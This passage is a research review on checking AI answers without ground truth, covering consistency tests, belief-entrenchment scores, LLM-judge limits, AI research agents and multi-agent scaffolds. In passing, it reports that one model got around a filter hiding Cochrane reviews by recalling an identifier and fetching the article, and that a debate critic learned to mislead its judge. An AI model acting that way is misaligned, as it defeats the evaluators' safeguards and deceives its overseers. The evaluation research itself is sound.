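The effects of a policy are a matter of fact, even if nobody finds them out in time, but philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence of consciousness.

### The regress of checking

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask a second model to judge it. But the second model's verdict also needs checking, and so would a third's. In mathematics the checking can end with a proof checker, and in forecasting it ends when the outcome is known. In philosophy it usually ends when a person finds an answer convincing.

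Extra checks can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. Suppose developers use a model's verdicts on animal pain to train its successor. If the first model is wrong about fish, the second will probably be wrong too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Checking for contradictions may not reveal errors shared in this way.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific research. It found that 38% of them had a reported check on whether their ideas were new, but it found no reports of independent evidence that any of these checks was reliable.

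### Epistemic misalignment and misplaced trust

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what will happen as AI systems increasingly build the tools that help people find out what is true. Developers can improve a forecasting tool by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. For conceptual research, they might instead reward answers that people find helpful, and end up with a very persuasive tool that leads people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment, and it can happen even if the tool isn't seeking power. As a result, people might hand the future over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

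Most tools can become fairly useful without an outcome or proof to check against, because they can rely on the underlying model's generally sensible judgment. The lack of a check becomes a problem when developers try to make a tool very good, because they cannot tell whether a change improved it.

Forethought's other main worry is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others use. A mediocre or slanted tool released early could therefore stay dominant after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models already select much of the information people receive, often in place of a search engine.

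The proposed remedies include collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as recordings of researchers' discussions or examples of wise decisions. Forethought also wants people to study how current tools mislead their users and to keep open records that outsiders can audit. Organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate tools instead of building them. Another idea is to design self-play training, in which a model improves by playing against itself, so that there is some reason to expect more training to bring the model closer to the truth.

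Audits seem more useful against lock-in than against epistemic misalignment. An auditor can discover that a tool favours its owner's products, but an auditor who reads every step of an argument about consciousness still has to judge whether the argument is good. Self-play has risks too. In the debate training described earlier, the critic learned to mislead the judge, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers. Forethought acknowledges that it has no clear picture of the solutions.

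### What contradictions reveal

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, so we can tell before the vote that something is wrong. Whether or not the law passes, one forecast will have a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% would lower the total to 0.50 in either case, so the contradiction is certain to make the forecasts less accurate than they could have been.

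Other rules work the same way. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, and a discovery can't be more likely by 2035 than by 2045. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues built a test from such rules. They asked language models sets of logically related questions and measured how much a trader could earn by betting against the contradictions. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores.

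But a consistent forecaster can do much worse than an inconsistent one. Someone who gives the law a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is consistent. If the law fails, their squared errors add up to 1.62, about three times the total for the forecaster who gave each outcome 60%. Larger sets of beliefs can also be consistent and false, as when astronomers for centuries fitted the movements of the planets into systems with the earth at the centre.

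A contradiction also doesn't show which belief to give up. Suppose a model holds that only beings that feel pain can be wronged, that no program feels pain, and that deleting a certain program would wrong it. At least one of these must be false, but the model could become consistent by dropping a true one.

Contradictions may help show whether a model's answers are slanted. Forethought suggested in 2024 that independent evaluators measure how often a model's answers to different audiences contradict each other. Evaluators could also test whether its answers become more evasive when a question involves its developer's commercial interests. Neither test requires them to know the right answer.

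### Predictable changes of mind

People who weigh evidence well can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them. If they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measure that doesn't need correct answers. They recorded a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, and fitted a straight line:

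change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + random error

The Martingale Score, M, should be zero if a model's starting belief doesn't predict how that belief changes. Suppose a model starts at 30%, 50% and 70% on three questions and ends at 20%, 50% and 80%. Its beliefs have moved by −10, 0 and +10 points, so M is 0.5. The model has become more confident of whatever it already leaned towards, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

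The study tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a belief that started 20 points above the average gained about two more points per step than an average belief. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

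On the forecasting questions, He et al. found that scores further from zero went with less accurate forecasts. They didn't find this link for paper decisions, perhaps because those decisions are noisy, and they couldn't test for it on the forum questions, which have no answer key. So the evidence that the score tracks accuracy comes from forecasting, where the score is least needed because outcomes eventually show how accurate the forecasts were.

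A positive score can result from good reasoning if the starting belief was too cautious. For example, the recalibration step in the AIA Forecaster pushes forecasts further from 50%. These changes are entirely predictable, so they would produce a positive score, but they made the forecasts more accurate. A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since a model that never changes its belief, whatever the evidence, would get one.

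### How far a few trusted answers go

Experts can settle some questions that a model can't, so an evaluator might have a model judge thousands of answers and use a small number of expert verdicts to correct for its errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how much this can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed.

Their paper shows why the judge needs correcting, especially when it is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, and model B gets them right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks a model wrong whenever they disagree, which happens only where the model is right and the judge is wrong. It therefore gives A 95 and B 85.

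The standard correction measures the judge's average error on a sample that experts have also graded:

corrected score = judge's average score + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) in the expert-graded sample

This removes the bias, but the size of the judge's error is itself uncertain when the sample is small. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many answers the judge grades, an optimal correction makes each expert verdict worth at most this many:

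1 ÷ (1 − r²)

If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth (r²) can't exceed one half. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 would still need at least 500.

The saving in expert verdicts can be small even when the judge is more accurate than the model. In the earlier reward hacking example, the judge started out right more often than the model, and its verdicts had a 0.62 correlation with the truth. At that correlation, each expert verdict is worth at most 1.6 expert verdicts without the judge, so the evaluation still needs about 615 of the 1,000 expert verdicts. In tests on general knowledge questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and then mainly when leading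 models graded a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than answering. It also assumes that the experts grade a random sample, although more careful sampling rarely helped much in the tests. For the hardest questions in philosophy, even half of the required ground truth is more than anyone has, so the theorem is more discouraging than it sounds.

It is usually impossible to remove a judge's bias without trusted verdicts. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) considered judges that choose the better of two answers. If longer answers usually win, the judge may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may be better. We would expect exactly the same choices if every long answer were slightly better and the judge's bias toward length were slightly weaker, so more comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

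One check is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. When Xu and colleagues tested pairs with equal content, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate version every time. This works because people can change an answer's wording without changing its content. A judge's bias towards a philosophical position is harder to isolate, since changing the position changes the content.

Expert verdicts can also be wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity.

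### AI systems that do research

Scientific research is an intermediate case, because it combines calculations that someone can repeat with interpretations that nobody can check so directly. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, reading papers and writing reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

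| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos was least accurate on synthesis statements, which required interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think it confused statistically significant results with scientifically important ones, and the evaluators noticed that it often overstated its claims. Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

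Combining medical evidence is also difficult for AI systems. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested eight models and research agents on questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the relevant studies on a medical question. The systems searched the web for evidence while a filter hid the reviews. The best scored 0.337 on a scale where 1 means the conclusion included every fact in the experts' conclusion and nothing the review didn't support.

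Without the filter, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.17, partly because systems could copy the experts' conclusions. One model bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identifier and fetching the article from a database.

A system can score low even if most of what it wrote was true, because a true statement counts against it if the review doesn't support it. Two doctors who graded the same statements also gave the same label only 69% of the time. But Jung and colleagues also tested widely used tools that could read the reviews, including Google's AI Overviews. These scored between 0.361 and 0.522 and sometimes contradicted the experts' conclusions.

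Better records make it easier to see whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a research system called Xcientist with three others. With a fixed budget for checking, auditors could not verify 7.2% of Xcientist's records, compared with 42% to 59% for the other systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched for more evidence on the unverified records and found that the claim had drifted from the evidence in one of Xcientist's 26 and in 34 of the other systems' 172. People reviewed 20 of the audit's labels and kept 14. Although they could find evidence that the automated audit had lacked, the result shows that the audit needs checking too.

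In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) used a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They gave their system data on a blood cancer and, as a control, a randomised version of the data. Any discovery in randomised data is probably spurious, and the system distinguished the real patterns from the random ones. Some of its hypotheses also held up in a separate group of patients.

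AI agents check one another's work best when they can run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies tested small language models, so agents could check the results by running code. When they did, their checks were reliable. Nearly a third of the agents in the first laboratory also openly corrected their own mistakes before publishing a study. But the agents had few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

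### Can people be the final check?

Having a model explain its answer can make people worse at judging whether the answer is right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people work faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that were convincing. In an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on mistaken AI advice when the system made them stop and think than when it only gave explanations. Fok and Weld concluded that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify.

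Smaller pieces aren't always easier to judge. In experiments from 2020, Saunders and colleagues showed each person one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Pointing people to possible mistakes seems to work better. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. The human judges in the debate experiments also improved, but they were right less than 60% of the time.

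Zhang and colleagues describe when a person could safely accept a claim even if they can't follow the whole argument or see inside the model. Their method comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. The person makes a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. They reject the claim if any check fails, and accept it only after it has passed enough checks to make a false acceptance unlikely.

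For example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a list of ten requirements that it must meet. Each time, the organiser picks one at random and compares it with the original records. If one requirement fails, a random check misses it 90% of the time, but a faulty schedule has less than a 5% chance of surviving 29 checks:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This holds however cleverly the model answers, as long as the organiser makes no mistakes. If the organiser gets each check right only 99% of the time, a faulty schedule still has less than a 5% chance of passing. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule falls to 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, because a single mistake can lead the organiser to reject it.

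The organiser would do better to go through the list once, which takes ten checks. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them. For example, when two large tables of numbers are multiplied, a quick random test exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Five such tests, done correctly, leave at most about a 3% chance of accepting a wrong result. But a few random checks would probably miss a single flaw hidden among hundreds of steps in an argument, which is also why obfuscated arguments are hard to defeat in a debate.

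The method has not yet been tested with people. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a second language model took the person's place, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The proofs cover only statements that are definitely true or false. A reader can use such checks on the studies and calculations cited in a philosophical argument. But nobody knows how likely a wrong philosophical argument is to fail a reader's challenge, so we can't measure how much evidence passing one provides.

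Forethought has proposed testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with a model. Worse answers would suggest that the model is misleading them. The test needs questions with known answers, so it can show whether a model misleads people about the history of a policy, but not about what the policy will do in 50 years.

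## Do stronger models still need scaffolds?

Stronger models need less help with reasoning, but they still need something outside their weights to supply recent evidence and check their answers. Planners, critics and teams of agents have raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others, so their value is less clear.

### Two views

On one view, each generation of models can do unaided what the previous generation needed scaffolds to do. Reasoning models, for example, now do much of the checking that once required a separate prompt. The old scaffold then becomes useless, or even harmful if it causes errors the model would not have made without it.

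Programming offers some support for this. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an older test in which a better setup raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a frontier model has since reached about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. The newer model did better with little structure than the older one did with a lot, but more structure might raise its score further.

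On the other view, scaffolds supply what no model has alone: evidence from after its training, checks that don't share its mistakes, and a record that people can audit. Both views can be right because they concern different parts of a scaffold.

### When do extra agents help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, varied the model and the scaffold separately. They ran up to nine models on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in total. All versions had the same tools and prompts and matched reasoning budgets.

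In the independent teams, agents worked without communicating, and a final step joined their outputs without a vote. Decentralised teams discussed the task. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with discussion.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
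| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The table makes the teams look better than they were overall because it shows only the best of four. Averaged over all four, the change from a single agent was −0.3%.

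Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. But in Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item in three moves. A team of agents had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

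Kim and colleagues also derived a rule for when to add agents. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × b

Here b is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which the researchers convert to an accuracy of about 45%. Above that level, adding agents tends to worsen performance. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

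The exact threshold is doubtful. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way, and each of the 16 predictions rested on only 20 tasks. The table also contains exceptions. The best team gained on office tasks, where a single agent was already right 62.9% of the time, but gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent was right 34.4% of the time. Whether a task divides into parts seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does it.

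Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, about the same as single agents, but took 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2.

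*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such limits. As a team of agents nears its saturation point, adding more helps little, and further improvement requires a different change, such as making the agents less likely to fail together.

### A follow-up with customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team of three agents built on the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an agent that gave advice on company policy. They limited how many tokens the team could write.

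Over about 7,950 conversations, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the typical token use. It also made no measurable difference to wrongful database changes, the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

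Some of this gap may come from a design fault. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it departed from its instructions about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't repeat the main experiment with it. They also used small and mid-sized models, so the result is better evidence against this particular team of agents than against teams of the strongest models.

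### Do scaffolds matter less for stronger models?

Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and using tools. In another, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models.

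On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold mattered less for Anthropic's stronger models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, with Opus scoring 56% with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault.

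This is weaker evidence against absorption than it looks. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning, the ability most likely to replace a planner. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the 28-point gap.

The study also measured the cost per correct answer, which is total spending divided by the number of correct answers. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate combination, at 86.0%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. With the planner, actor and rater, the same model scored 75.2% and cost $0.41. The most expensive combination, Sonnet with those three roles, cost $1.20, partly because failed requests still used tokens.

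Planning can save money. On the harder questions, the simplest scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for the plan-first scaffold. The costs are estimates based on token counts.

Two scaffolds with equal scores can also succeed on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 26 with both. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 184 software problems with at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 with the best scaffold and 52 with every one of the five. Some of this variation is probably luck, since repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve somewhat different tasks.

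Models can also come to depend on a particular scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its developer's own scaffold than in the benchmark's general one, although the test covered only ten scenarios. The paper suggests that training may have adapted some other models to the same scaffold. If so, a strong model might do badly on a task it could otherwise do because the scaffold is unfamiliar.

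### Can a system predict which questions need debate?

A compute-heavy scaffold would be easier to justify if a system could use it only where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, May 2026) tested this with two small open models. Each model answered in three ways: with a single answer, by a vote among three samples, and through a debate in which two agents criticised each other before a moderator decided. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question.

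| Model and questions | Single answer | Vote | Debate | At least one method right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step factual questions | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, multi-step factual questions | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, primary-school mathematics | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, primary-school mathematics | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

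No method was best everywhere. A system that always picked the right method would have gained about 14 points on the factual questions, though part of that gain comes from having three chances to be right.

The most successful rule was to hold a debate only when the three samples gave three different answers. It beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, differences that could easily be due to chance. Those gains were 11% and 19% of what choosing perfectly between voting and debate would have achieved.

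Debate was safe when Llama's three samples all differed, correcting 16 wrong votes and spoiling only two right ones. But the rule would have skipped 31 of the 47 debates (66%) that corrected a wrong vote, because at least two samples had agreed. The paper's summary describes that 66% as unanimous votes, but its detailed results imply that only 17 of the 47 were unanimous.

Despite equal limits, a typical debate on the factual questions used 422 to 518 tokens and a typical vote used 26 to 117, so voting could have used many more samples. Hu and colleagues tested only two small models, so their results don't show how often frontier models would benefit from debate.

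### What makers of forecasting bots reported

Metaculus's tournaments test many scaffolds built around similar models. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. The winning bot had an elaborate scaffold and scored 5,899. A plain Metaculus bot using o3, one of the winner's models, scored 5,131, and the difference was within the margin of error.

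Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers for the Fall 2025 tournament and reached a different conclusion, that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses frontier models. By then, 34 of the 39 used a frontier model, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). The top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each bot with its rivals. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so the scaffolds were worth roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, and Metaculus' own estimate is 9 months.

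Those plain bots already searched the news and averaged five forecasts, so the nine months is only what scaffolding adds beyond search and averaging. The total value should be larger. But comparing only the top five bots with the baseline exaggerates what a typical scaffold adds, because some bots reach the top partly through luck.

Better results also cost more. Prize winners made about 28 model calls per question and non-winners about seven. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half.

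The survey can't show which choices caused the better scores. Metaculus required only winners to reply, so just ten of the 39 respondents were non-winners. The makers described their own bots, and those who paid for more calls may also have spent more time fixing bugs. The headline finding also follows partly from arithmetic. If nearly everyone uses similar models, the choice of model can't explain much of the difference in scores, even if scaffolds are no more useful than before.

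The next survey didn't confirm the more specific advice. Among the autumn winners, those who capped their most extreme forecasts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), as did those who calculated how often similar events had happened (0.38). Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers spring 2026, reports correlations of −0.03 and 0.02 for the same two practices across all the bots analysed. None of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant correlation with score after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4.

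### What models have absorbed

The evidence that models absorb parts of their scaffolds is strongest for instructions to reason step by step and look for mistakes. Developers now train models to do both, at least in mathematics and programming. *Harness Engineering* also cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the parts of one scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3 and connecting software by 2.2, while the written instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. This single experiment suggests that instructions are easier to do without than memory or tools.

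Strong models also seem to need less help splitting a question that fits in a single prompt, as tests by Madhwal and colleagues showed. This evidence is moderately strong for short questions, but it doesn't cover material too long for a model to use well at once.

Weaker models still gain a lot from scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models build scaffolds to help a weaker one answer questions that require working out what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's accuracy from 48.9% to 91.2%, and scaffolds that relied more on fixed rules and code tended to do better. Stronger target models made fewer errors for a scaffold to fix and had more correct answers that it could turn into wrong ones. With AuditForecast, GPT-5.4-mini forecast about as well as GPT-5.4 did with an ordinary search agent.

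The evidence is too mixed to say whether models can now do the work of planners, critics and teams themselves. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that strong models gain less from teams, while Starace's suggest that they can still gain a great deal from planning.

### What models cannot absorb

Training can't teach a model about events that happen after training ends. Search improved every model in FABench, which is strong evidence that it still helps. Models can take over deciding what to look up and when to stop, but they still need a connection to the outside world.

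A model cannot independently check its own work, because it will probably overlook the same cases when testing the work as it did when producing it. The case for outside checks is strongest where a proof checker can verify the work, and weaker where the checker is a second model, which may make the same errors as the first.

An audit trail also has to come from outside the model, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A program can log every search, source and calculation whether or not the model mentions them. There is little evidence that such records make answers more accurate. There is better, though still limited, evidence that they help people see where a conclusion goes beyond its sources, as in the audit of Xcientist.
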